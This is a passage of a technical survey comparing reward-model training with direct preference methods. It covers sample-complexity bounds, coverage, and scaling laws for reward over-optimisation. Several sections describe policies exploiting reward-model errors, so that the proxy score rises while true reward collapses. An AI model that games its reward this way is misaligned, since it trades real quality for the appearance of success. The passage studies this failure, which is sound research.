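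The finite-class bound gives more useful numbers for the same structure because it bounds the share of misordered pairs and has small constants. A sparse head consists of a choice of k features and a 16-bit weight for each, so the logarithm of the class size is log C(d, k) + 11.09k, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d.

| Trained part of the reward model | Logarithm of class size | Permitted gap with 92,900 comparisons |
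|---|---|---|
| 10 features, known in advance | 111 | 2.4 points |
| 10 features out of 4,096 | 179 | 3.1 points |
| 172 features out of 4,096 | 2,618 | 12 points |
| 307 features out of 4,096 | 4,492 | 16 points |
| All 4,096 features | 45,430 | 49 points |

Not knowing which ten features matter adds less than one percentage point to the error bound. At the measured sparsity, the bound is loose but no longer vacuous. A reward model that misorders 25% of its training pairs would misorder at most 37% to 41% of new pairs from the same source, compared with 50% for random guessing.

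This guarantee doesn't require the intractable search either. It covers every head with k non-zero weights, so a developer can fit a head with the ℓ1 penalty, delete all but the 172 largest weights, and measure the training error of the resulting head. The developer has to choose k in advance or add a small term to the bound for trying several values. The backbone also must not depend on the comparisons counted in the bound. If an earlier round of reward training on the same data shaped the features, the number of functions that training could have returned is far larger than the table indicates.

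### Few directions of change

Freezing the backbone may exclude the true reward, and developers rarely do it. A weaker assumption is that fine-tuning changes the backbone in only a few directions. Shi and colleagues mention low-rank structure as an alternative to sparsity and cite a 2020 paper by Aghajanyan and colleagues on *intrinsic dimension*. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of adjustable values needed for good performance when a fixed random map spreads those values over all the network's weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues reported that a RoBERTa model, an earlier language model, could reach 90% of its full performance on a paraphrase-recognition task with 200 values.

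If a reward model needed only 200 such values at 16 bits each, the logarithm of the class size would be about 2,200 and the permitted gap would be 11 points, whether the network had 1 billion weights or 70 billion. The developer would have to draw the random map before looking at the comparisons and train in that small space. Evidence that good solutions exist in that space isn't enough, because ordinary training could still return a function outside it.

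The paraphrase result doesn't show how many values a reward model needs, because recognising a paraphrase is a narrow task and a general reward model has to score advice, code and stories. Repeating the experiment with preference data would take little compute. Researchers could train reward models in random subspaces of 100 to 100,000 dimensions and record where accuracy levels off. Doing the same for DPO's implicit reward would test the simple-reward hypothesis more directly than any experiment discussed so far, since the hypothesis implies that the explicit model's accuracy levels off at a lower dimension.

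Low-rank adapters, a popular way to save memory in fine-tuning, resemble this idea but leave too many trainable weights for the finite-class bound to be useful. They reduce the count by a factor of a thousand or more, while the bound requires a factor of many millions. An adapter leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. A network with 32 layers and two adapted matrices in each still has 4.2 million trainable weights, so the logarithm of the class size is about 46.5 million and the permitted gap is nearly 16 on a scale that ends at 1. Even with a single rank-1 adapter, which has 8,192 weights, the permitted gap is 0.70.

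### Bounds for the function that training finds

Compression bounds charge for the function that training returns instead of for the whole class. Before looking at the comparisons, one fixes a code that gives each possible function its own binary description, with no description forming the start of another. A function with a description of C bits receives a share 2^(−C) of the tolerated failure probability δ. For codes of this kind the shares sum to at most 1, so the total risk stays below δ. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each function with its own share, gives

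true error ≤ training error + sqrt( (C log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n ).

A function with a short description gets a tight bound even if it belongs to an enormous class. Description length is close to the effective complexity in Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, and it measures simplicity with a number that one can calculate after training. Because the pretrained checkpoint doesn't depend on the comparisons, only the change from it has to be described.

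PAC-Bayes bounds are related, but they replace the description length with a KL divergence. One adds random noise to the trained weights and measures how far the resulting distribution is from one fixed in advance, such as noise of the same size around the checkpoint. If the noise has standard deviation s, the divergence is the squared distance the weights moved, divided by 2s². For a permitted gap of 10 points with 92,900 comparisons, the divergence can't exceed about 1,850. Spread over 6.9 billion weights, that allows a typical weight to move by less than a thousandth of s. The bound is therefore useful only if the reward model still ranks well after one adds noise to every weight that is typically over a thousand times larger than the change from training.

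Lotfi and colleagues have used compression since 2023 to prove non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but those bounds concern next-token prediction, where data is plentiful. If each of a trillion tokens counted as an independent example, a bound with a generalization gap of 0.1, for an error between 0 and 1, would allow a compressed model of up to 3.6 gigabytes. With 92,900 comparisons, the limit for the same gap is 335 bytes. A successful bound for pretraining therefore doesn't suggest that one is achievable for reward modelling.

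Three hundred and thirty-five bytes isn't obviously too little, though. It would hold about 167 weights at 16 bits, or more at lower precision, which is close to the size of a sparse head or a small random subspace. A developer could compress a reward model's changes to that size and check how many training comparisons the compressed version still orders correctly. If the compressed version did nearly as well as the original, this would be the first direct measurement of a simple learned reward. The guarantee would cover only the compressed network, and the uncompressed one might generalise better or worse. To compare the two-stage method fairly with DPO, the developer would also need to compress a DPO policy trained on the same data, since a short description of the reward favours the two-stage method only if the policy needs a longer one.

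### Convergence rates for deep reward models

Statisticians often base guarantees on an assumption that the true function is smooth, rather than on the number of weights. A smooth function doesn't change abruptly between similar inputs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) establishes a convergence rate for deep networks that are fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss and take a language model's embedding of the text as input. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, like the hidden representation h. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) has the same aim and cites the statistical literature on regression with deep networks.

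In that literature, the squared error in estimating a function of D inputs typically shrinks like n^(−2s/(2s + D)), where n is the number of samples and s measures smoothness. With D = 4,096 and s = 2, multiplying the data by 92,900 reduces the error by about 1%, and halving the error would take 2^1025 times as much data. Smoothness alone therefore can't justify a reward model on a long embedding. The useful assumption is again low dimension. If the texts vary along only ten directions, the relevant D falls to 10, and halving the error takes about 11 times as much data.

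These results concern reward models and allow the reward to be a function of the embedding that is too complicated for a linear head to represent, but they still treat the embedding as given. Showing that explicit reward models have an advantage over a direct method also requires a corresponding lower bound for the direct method, not just a rate for the reward models.

Sun and Shen also argue that a reward model doesn't need to learn the true scores. It only needs to rank responses correctly, which any increasing transformation of the true reward does. They call this property order consistency, show that the Bradley-Terry model has it, and propose ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative. They compared these approaches in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups with six base models. Order consistency is enough for best-of-N selection, but not for the exact solution of the KL-penalised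 objective, which also depends on the size of the score gaps.

### Learning to check an answer

Theorists have also asked whether learning to check answers takes less data than learning to produce them. *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) builds a robotics method on one such result, by Setlur and colleagues. When experts solve the same problem in many different ways, a policy that imitates n expert solutions falls short of the expert by at least order σ/√n, where σ measures how varied the solutions are. The error of a learned verifier shrinks like H/n, where H is the number of steps in a solution. With σ = 1 and H = 53, the verifier's rate is smaller beyond about 2,800 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

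Intuitively, the difference arises because an imitator has to reproduce a distribution of solutions, while a verifier can accept all of them without learning how often experts use each. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to open objects such as doors and drawers without knowing in advance how they moved. A policy that took account of its earlier attempts failed on 20% of objects, while a simpler policy combined with a learned verifier failed on 2%.

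This doesn't settle the comparison between RLHF and DPO, because the two learners in Setlur and colleagues' analysis learn from different data. The imitator gets only demonstrations and the verifier also gets rewards, whereas DPO and a reward model learn from the same comparisons. The rates as Li and colleagues restate them also don't include a measure of how rich the verifier class is, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much data a larger verifier needs.

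*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that check a chain of reasoning step by step. It distinguishes soundness errors, in which the verifier accepts a wrong step, from completeness errors, in which it rejects a correct one. It reports an earlier result that, for solutions drawn from a fixed source, the number of examples needed to learn to locate the first wrong step grows linearly with the VC dimension of the verifier class. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks it generally grows with the number of weights, so the number of examples needed again depends on the size of the model.

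If the verifier must never accept a wrong step, the earlier result requires a number of examples that grows with the size of the class instead of its logarithm. With ten known features and 16-bit weights, the class has about 10⁴⁸ members, and the natural logarithm of that number is only 111. Balcan and colleagues therefore allow a limited number of soundness errors. They also drop the assumption that solutions come from a fixed source, because a model that responds to a verifier's feedback changes which solutions the verifier receives.

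In their setting, the verifier learns from an arbitrary sequence of solutions, and the guarantee limits its total number of mistakes. Suppose there are 16,384 possible verifiers, one of them correct, and the learner checks one step at a time. If accepting a wrong step (a soundness error) counts the same as rejecting a correct one (a completeness error), the learner can follow the majority of the verifiers still consistent with the evidence. Each mistake then rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most 14 mistakes. A learner that must never make a soundness error can accept a step only when all remaining verifiers accept it, and a mistaken rejection may rule out just one verifier, so it could make up to 16,383 mistakes. Balcan and colleagues define a new dimension that gives the best achievable trade-off between these extremes for any class of verifiers, and they show that allowing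 one more soundness error can sometimes prevent an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors.

This theory covers a policy that changes during training, which the finite-class bound does not. But it assumes that the class contains a perfect verifier and that an expert can point to the first wrong step. Human preferences give only a noisy choice between two finished responses, so the results fit a reward model for mathematical proofs better than one for summaries. Nobody has calculated the new dimension for a large language model.

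### When the assumed structure is wrong

These guarantees depend on the true reward having the assumed structure. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data, DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's actual choices, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair of responses appears in the dataset. If some policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward, DPO finds that policy and the weights don't matter. If no policy does, the result depends on which pairs the developer collected.

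In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy chooses each one third of the time. The policy class has a single weight θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so any policy in the class that makes B more likely than C makes A less likely than C. Gopalan and colleagues analyse large β, but β = 1 is just as easy to work out.

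| Method and data | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

When almost every comparison is between A and C, DPO sets θ to 1 to match the observed preference for A. This makes B, the best response, the least likely one, and the policy ends up worse than the reference even with unlimited data that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With a balanced dataset, DPO prefers B. RLHF with the true reward can't fall below the reference policy's expected reward, because staying at the reference is always an option. In Shi and colleagues' examples of misspecification, DPO did worse than RLHF, and this example shows that it can also leave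 the policy worse than it was before fine-tuning. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant that adds extra variables to the loss so that the implicit reward can leave the restricted set. They report that it consistently outperforms DPO on held-out human preferences.

A reward model can have the same problem, because fitting it with the logistic loss is the same weighted projection onto the reward class. Suppose the policy is unrestricted but the reward class contains only scores of the form θ, −θ and 0 for A, B and C. If most comparisons are between A and C, the fitted reward ranks A first and B last, and reinforcement learning then makes B the least likely response. Limiting a head to 172 features reduces the permitted gap from 49 points to 12, but if the true reward needs other features, the fitted scores will depend on which responses the labellers compared.

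## From an accurate reward model to a good policy

A developer can measure a finished reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, whatever the model's size, so vacuous bounds are arguably a minor problem. But the measurement holds only for comparisons from the same source, and policy training moves the policy's responses away from that source.

### What a held-out test certifies

Suppose the developer holds out 83,800 independent comparisons. For one reward model, fixed before the test, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between measured and true accuracy, with 95% confidence, to

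sqrt( log(2/0.05) / (2 × 83,800) ) = sqrt( 3.69 / 167,600 ) = 0.0047,

or about half a percentage point.

Reusing the test set weakens this guarantee. If the developer tests 1,000 reward models, all fixed in advance, and keeps the best, the margin grows to 0.8 points. It grows further if the developer uses each result to decide what to train next. Even if the developer learns only whether each new reward model beats the previous best, 100 rounds could lead to any of about 2^100 reward models, and the margin is 2.1 points. If the developer trains on the held-out comparisons, almost any setting of the weights could result, and the permitted gap for a 6.9-billion-weight network is back in the hundreds.

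A change in the source of the responses can raise the error rate more. Let C be the largest factor by which the new source makes any response more probable than the old one did. A pair contains two responses, so its probability can rise by a factor of up to C², and so can the share of misordered pairs. An error rate of 1% could rise to 4% if C is 2, and to 100% if C is 10. Liu and colleagues warn that in RLHF the policy may drift far enough to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

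### A bad policy from a reward model that is 99% accurate

Suppose a prompt has 200 possible responses, which are equally likely under the reference policy and have true rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The reward model scores 199 of them correctly but ranks the worst response above the rest. Of the 19,900 pairs of different responses, it misorders only the 199 that include the worst one. Its accuracy is therefore exactly 99%, and a held-out test would confirm this.

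Now use the reward model for best-of-N selection from the reference policy. The worst response wins whenever it is among the samples.

| Number of samples N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Selecting from a few samples helps because the worst response is rarely among them. With 1,000 samples, the worst response almost certainly appears, and the result is far worse than with no selection.

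With a KL-penalised policy, the outcome also depends on how high the wrong score is. Suppose β is 0.05. If the reward model gives the worst response a score of 1.005, just above that of the best one, the exact solution chooses that response 9.6% of the time and gets an average true reward of 0.86. If the reward model gives it a score of 2, the policy chooses it almost always and gets an average true reward of about 0. The two reward models rank every pair identically, so they would get the same result on any test of ranking accuracy.

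The developer could discover the problem by labelling fresh pairs that include the trained policy's responses. A few hundred human comparisons between the trained policy and the reference would also show directly that training had failed, whatever the size of either network. But the developer can run such a test only after training the policy, and has to repeat it after every further round of training.

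### The coverage coefficient and the policy's loss

Chen and colleagues list limited coverage and the mismatch between the data and the target policy among the fundamental challenges of offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed dataset. Theorists measure the mismatch with a coverage coefficient. When the compared responses come from the reference policy, its simplest form is the C used above, the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

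Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it to bound how much a policy loses when it trains against an imperfect reward model. Write J(π) for expected true reward minus the KL penalty, π* for the policy that maximises it, and π̂ for the policy that maximises the same objective with the learned reward r̂ in place of the true reward r. Let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the reward model's error on a response. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* on the learned objective, and the KL terms are the same in both objectives,

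J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ average of e under π̂ − average of e under π*.

The trained policy does worse than the best policy only to the extent that the reward model overrates the trained policy's responses more than the best policy's. An error that is the same for every response therefore does no harm.

To connect this to the data, draw one response y₁ from π̂ and another y₂ from π*. An average is never larger than the root of the average square, so the loss is at most the root-mean-square of e(y₁) − e(y₂). Drawing both responses from the reference policy instead can reduce the average square by a factor of at most C². Taking the root gives

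loss ≤ C × sqrt( average of (e(y₁) − e(y₂))² under the reference policy ).

For the reward model that gives the worst response a score of 2, the root on the right is 0.20 and C is 200, so the bound allows a loss of 40. The actual loss is about 1.1. The bound is very loose, but it correctly does not guarantee a small loss for this reward model. If both the policy and the best policy had stayed within a factor of 2 of the reference, the bound would have been 0.4.

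The formula doesn't include the class size, but it does require the error in score gaps, which can't be determined from accuracy. A developer could estimate this error by having two people label each held-out pair independently. If p is the predicted probability that A wins, and o₁ and o₂ are the two labels (1 if A wins, 0 if not), the average of (p − o₁)(p − o₂) is an unbiased estimate of the squared error in p. If no true or learned score gap exceeds 1 and 41,900 pairs are labelled twice, an estimate of zero would show only that the root-mean-square error in the score gap is at most about 0.35, at 95% confidence. The same labelling effort determines accuracy to within half a percentage point, but gives a much weaker guarantee about the score-gap error, which is what matters for the policy.

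### Why direct methods need more coverage

Song and colleagues distinguish two conditions on the data. *Global coverage* requires a moderate C for every possible policy, so the reference must give every response a reasonable probability. *Local coverage* requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. They prove that local coverage is enough for RLHF, whereas DPO can fail without global coverage.

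Their counterexample has three responses. For example, suppose the reference policy chooses A and B half the time each and never chooses C, A and B are equally good, and β is 0.05. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for both A and B. Their probabilities are then e^(−2) times what the reference gives them, or about 7% each, and the remaining 86% goes to C. Because the two errors are equal, the predicted choice between A and B is exactly right, and no number of comparisons between them would reveal the problem. The KL divergence from the reference is infinite because the reference never chooses C, and so the policy's loss is infinite too.

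The infinity arises only when the reference probability is exactly zero, which a language model doesn't normally assign. If the probability of C were one in a billion, the KL penalty would subtract about 0.9 from the policy's reward, in addition to whatever the policy lost because C was a bad answer. Global coverage would then hold formally, but with a coefficient near a billion.

RLHF avoids this failure if the developer limits the reward model's scores to the range from −R′ to R′. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference then can't exceed 2R′/β, because a larger penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward. The reinforcement-learning stage applies the penalty to the policy's own samples, whereas DPO applies it only through the responses in the dataset.

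The protection this gives depends on β. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit on the KL divergence is 40 nats. A policy within that limit can still make a response e^40, or about 10^17, times more probable than the reference does, so the theorem's bound on the loss is finite but too large to be useful. With β = 1, the factor is at most 7.4, and the policy can't move far enough from the reference to improve much.

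Part of the separation comes from the assumptions. Song and colleagues cap the explicit rewards but not the implicit ones, arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise explicit rewards and have no natural way to do this for implicit ones. They show that DPO would get the same kind of guarantee as RLHF if it first discarded every policy too far from the reference. Their practical version, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and computes it on fresh samples from the policy. HyPO needs no reward model or new labels.

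On the Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4B model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8B one. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. Better regularisation evidently helps, but these win rates remained below published PPO results.

### Covering only one good policy

Covering every policy near the reference is still a strong requirement for a dataset. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) requires the data to cover only the policy that the learner wants to match. Its method first finds every reward function in the class that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward over this set, measured relative to the reward of a reference distribution. Theorists call this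 *pessimism*. If few comparisons include a certain response, some function in the set will score it badly, and the policy avoids it.

If the true reward belongs to the class, and leaving out a constant and the term for the failure probability, the loss relative to the target policy is at most

C_r · κ · sqrt( log N / n ).

Here n is the number of comparisons and N is the bracketing number, which is closely related to the covering number and is at most |R| for a finite class. The factor κ is large when people's choices hardly depend on differences in reward. For the logistic function, κ is 5.1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 150 if they lie between 0 and 5.

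This bound also grows with the size of the reward model. If C_r and the omitted constant are 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with 92,900 comparisons the bound is 0.18 for ten known features at 16 bits each and about 4,600 for a network with 6.9 billion weights. A held-out test can't replace the class term, because it bounds the error of only one reward model, while the pessimistic method has to consider every function that fits nearly as well.

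The size of the reward class also affects the coverage coefficient C_r. Each reward function in the class has an average error in comparing the target policy with the reference distribution, and C_r is the largest ratio of this error to the function's root-mean-square error on the training pairs, or zero if every ratio is negative. When the class contains every possible function, one of them can be right on nearly all the data and wrong only on a rare response that the target policy favours. In this worst case, C_r equals the square root of the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data. With linear rewards, an error on one response implies errors on others with similar features, so the error is more likely to show up in the data, and C_r can be much smaller. A richer class can therefore make the same data cover less, so class size is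 not a lesser problem for this method.

Zhan and colleagues also show that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. In the worst case, no method can reduce the loss below order sqrt((C − 1)/n), where C is the largest ratio for whole responses, so the data needed grows in proportion to C. C can be large even when the data covers each token well. If the target policy makes each token of a 53-token response 10% more probable than the data source does, the ratio for the whole response is about 156.

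The worst-case search is computationally hard in general, although Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation. Instead, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, achieve pessimism with a one-line change to DPO. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation and add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which is the average of (π/π_ref)² under the reference policy, minus 1. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a KL divergence of 13.8 from the reference, but a χ² divergence of 999,999.

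In χPO, Huang and colleagues' method, the implicit reward becomes β[log(π/π_ref) + π/π_ref]. For the two Reddit summaries in the first section, with a reward difference of 0.8 and a β of 0.05, the KL-penalised solution multiplied the odds of A over B by nearly nine million. χPO multiplies them by about 14 if B keeps its reference probability. Huang and colleagues prove a sample-complexity guarantee that, like Zhan and colleagues' result, requires coverage of a single policy. A direct method can therefore avoid needing global coverage without using a reward model or fresh samples.

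| Result | Method | What the data must cover | Where the size of the class enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | DPO | Every policy | Only through the error of the implicit reward |
| Song and colleagues | RLHF with capped rewards | Policies near the reference | Only through the error of the reward model |
| Zhan and colleagues | Pessimistic RLHF | The target policy | Through log N for the reward class, and through C_r |
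| Huang and colleagues | χPO | The target policy | Through the policy class, since there is no separate reward class |

None of these results shows that a reward model as large as the policy needs fewer comparisons than a direct method. Song and colleagues show that the two-stage method has an advantage in coverage, even when the reward isn't simple. But they assume that both methods' rewards are equally accurate, and don't establish how much data each method needs to reach that accuracy.

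### Over-optimisation and the size of the reward model

The rise and fall of true reward in the 200-response example has a well-known counterpart in real networks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6B "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled comparisons for smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and they then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and could then fall. For reinforcement learning, they described the gold score by

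R(d) = d(a − b log d), with d = sqrt(KL divergence from the starting policy),

which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The fitted coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and larger proxies reached higher gold scores. A 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B one but did not over-optimise more. These are old models, and the gold score is itself the output of a network, but the direction agrees with the newer experiments on reward-model size.

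Overoptimization also occurs without an explicit reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula describes direct methods when GPT-4 win rates replace the gold score. Its error was half that of a fit quadratic in the KL divergence. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length, similar to the preference for long answers in NVIDIA's 7B reward model.

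The most detailed recent measurement concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much any method can gain from M comparisons with a KL budget of K:

gain ≤ σ · sqrt( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of that many random draws lies about sqrt(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean. The theory assumes that labels carry no information about responses outside the dataset, so no one can use them to select a better response.

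With 92,900 comparisons and p = 1, the limit is 4.9 standard deviations, and ten times as much data raises it only to 5.4. The formula also suggests a KL budget of about log(pM), or at most 12 nats for this dataset, since going further risks over-optimisation without raising the limit. The DPO policies that Song and colleagues trained on the Reddit comparisons ended 45 and 69 nats from the reference. We can't conclude that they were over-optimised, because real reward models do generalise from one response to another, and a policy can move many nats through changes of style that don't affect quality.

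Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70B gold reward model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across values of N up to 8,192. For the 0.6B proxy, a curve in sqrt(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs, compared with 80.3% for a curve in sqrt(M). A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to sqrt(log M) for the test to distinguish them. The predicted form fitted best for the larger proxies. The fits were slightly worse with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold ranking.

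The experiment is better evidence for slow growth with more data than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so the curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. They did not use human preferences or train a policy. Instead, they used best-of-N to select responses from the reference policy, which makes a response at most N times as probable as it was under that policy. The coverage coefficient therefore never exceeded 8,192, whereas reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit.

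A small experiment with real policy training isolates the effect of the data more clearly. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) trained a policy to write programs with GRPO against a learned reward model, and measured the true reward by running the programs. With a frozen reward model, the learned score rose while the true reward fell by 90%. When they continually refitted the same reward model on a 10% stream of results from executed programs, the true reward ended six times higher than with the frozen one. The reward model's size stayed the same, so the improvement came from the new labels.

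They also show that a small reward class does not by itself prevent selection from lowering the true reward. In another test, the learned judge was a linear model that used only a program's length and its counts of tokens and adjacent token pairs. In best-of-N selection, the true reward of its choices peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while selection by execution reached 0.83. In a richer set of programs, the true reward levelled off instead of falling. Both settings are far simpler than preference fine-tuning, so they demonstrate a mechanism but don't indicate how often it occurs in practice.

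### Why accuracy doesn't predict how fast a policy improves

Even without over-optimisation, a more accurate reward model can be worse to train against. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues (2025) prove that policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the true reward slowly if the reward model has low *reward variance*, meaning that it gives similar scores to the responses the initial policy usually produces. The objective is then nearly flat around that policy.

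For example, suppose a policy chooses A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%, with true rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.01, 0 and 1. It orders every pair correctly, but it gives nearly the same score to A and B, which make up 99.9% of the policy's responses, so its reward variance is only 0.001. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.9. It wrongly ranks A above C, but its variance is 0.25. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, the first gradient step raises the true reward about 100 times as much with the second reward model as with the first.

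With enough training, the accurate reward model would lead to C and the inaccurate one to A, so the ranking depends on how long the developer trains. Algorithms that rescale rewards within each batch of samples would also reduce the difference in speed. So accuracy still matters, but the example shows that a single accuracy figure omits something that affects training.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If the policy already produced C half the time, the accurate reward model would have a variance of about 0.25 and train it quickly. Razin and colleagues conclude that different initial policies need different reward models, and that a benchmark can't identify the best one if it measures only accuracy or ignores the policy. This may help explain why reward models with very different scores on *RewardBench 2* produced policies of similar quality. A developer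 can check the variance before training, without human labels, by sampling several responses per prompt from the initial policy and comparing their reward scores.
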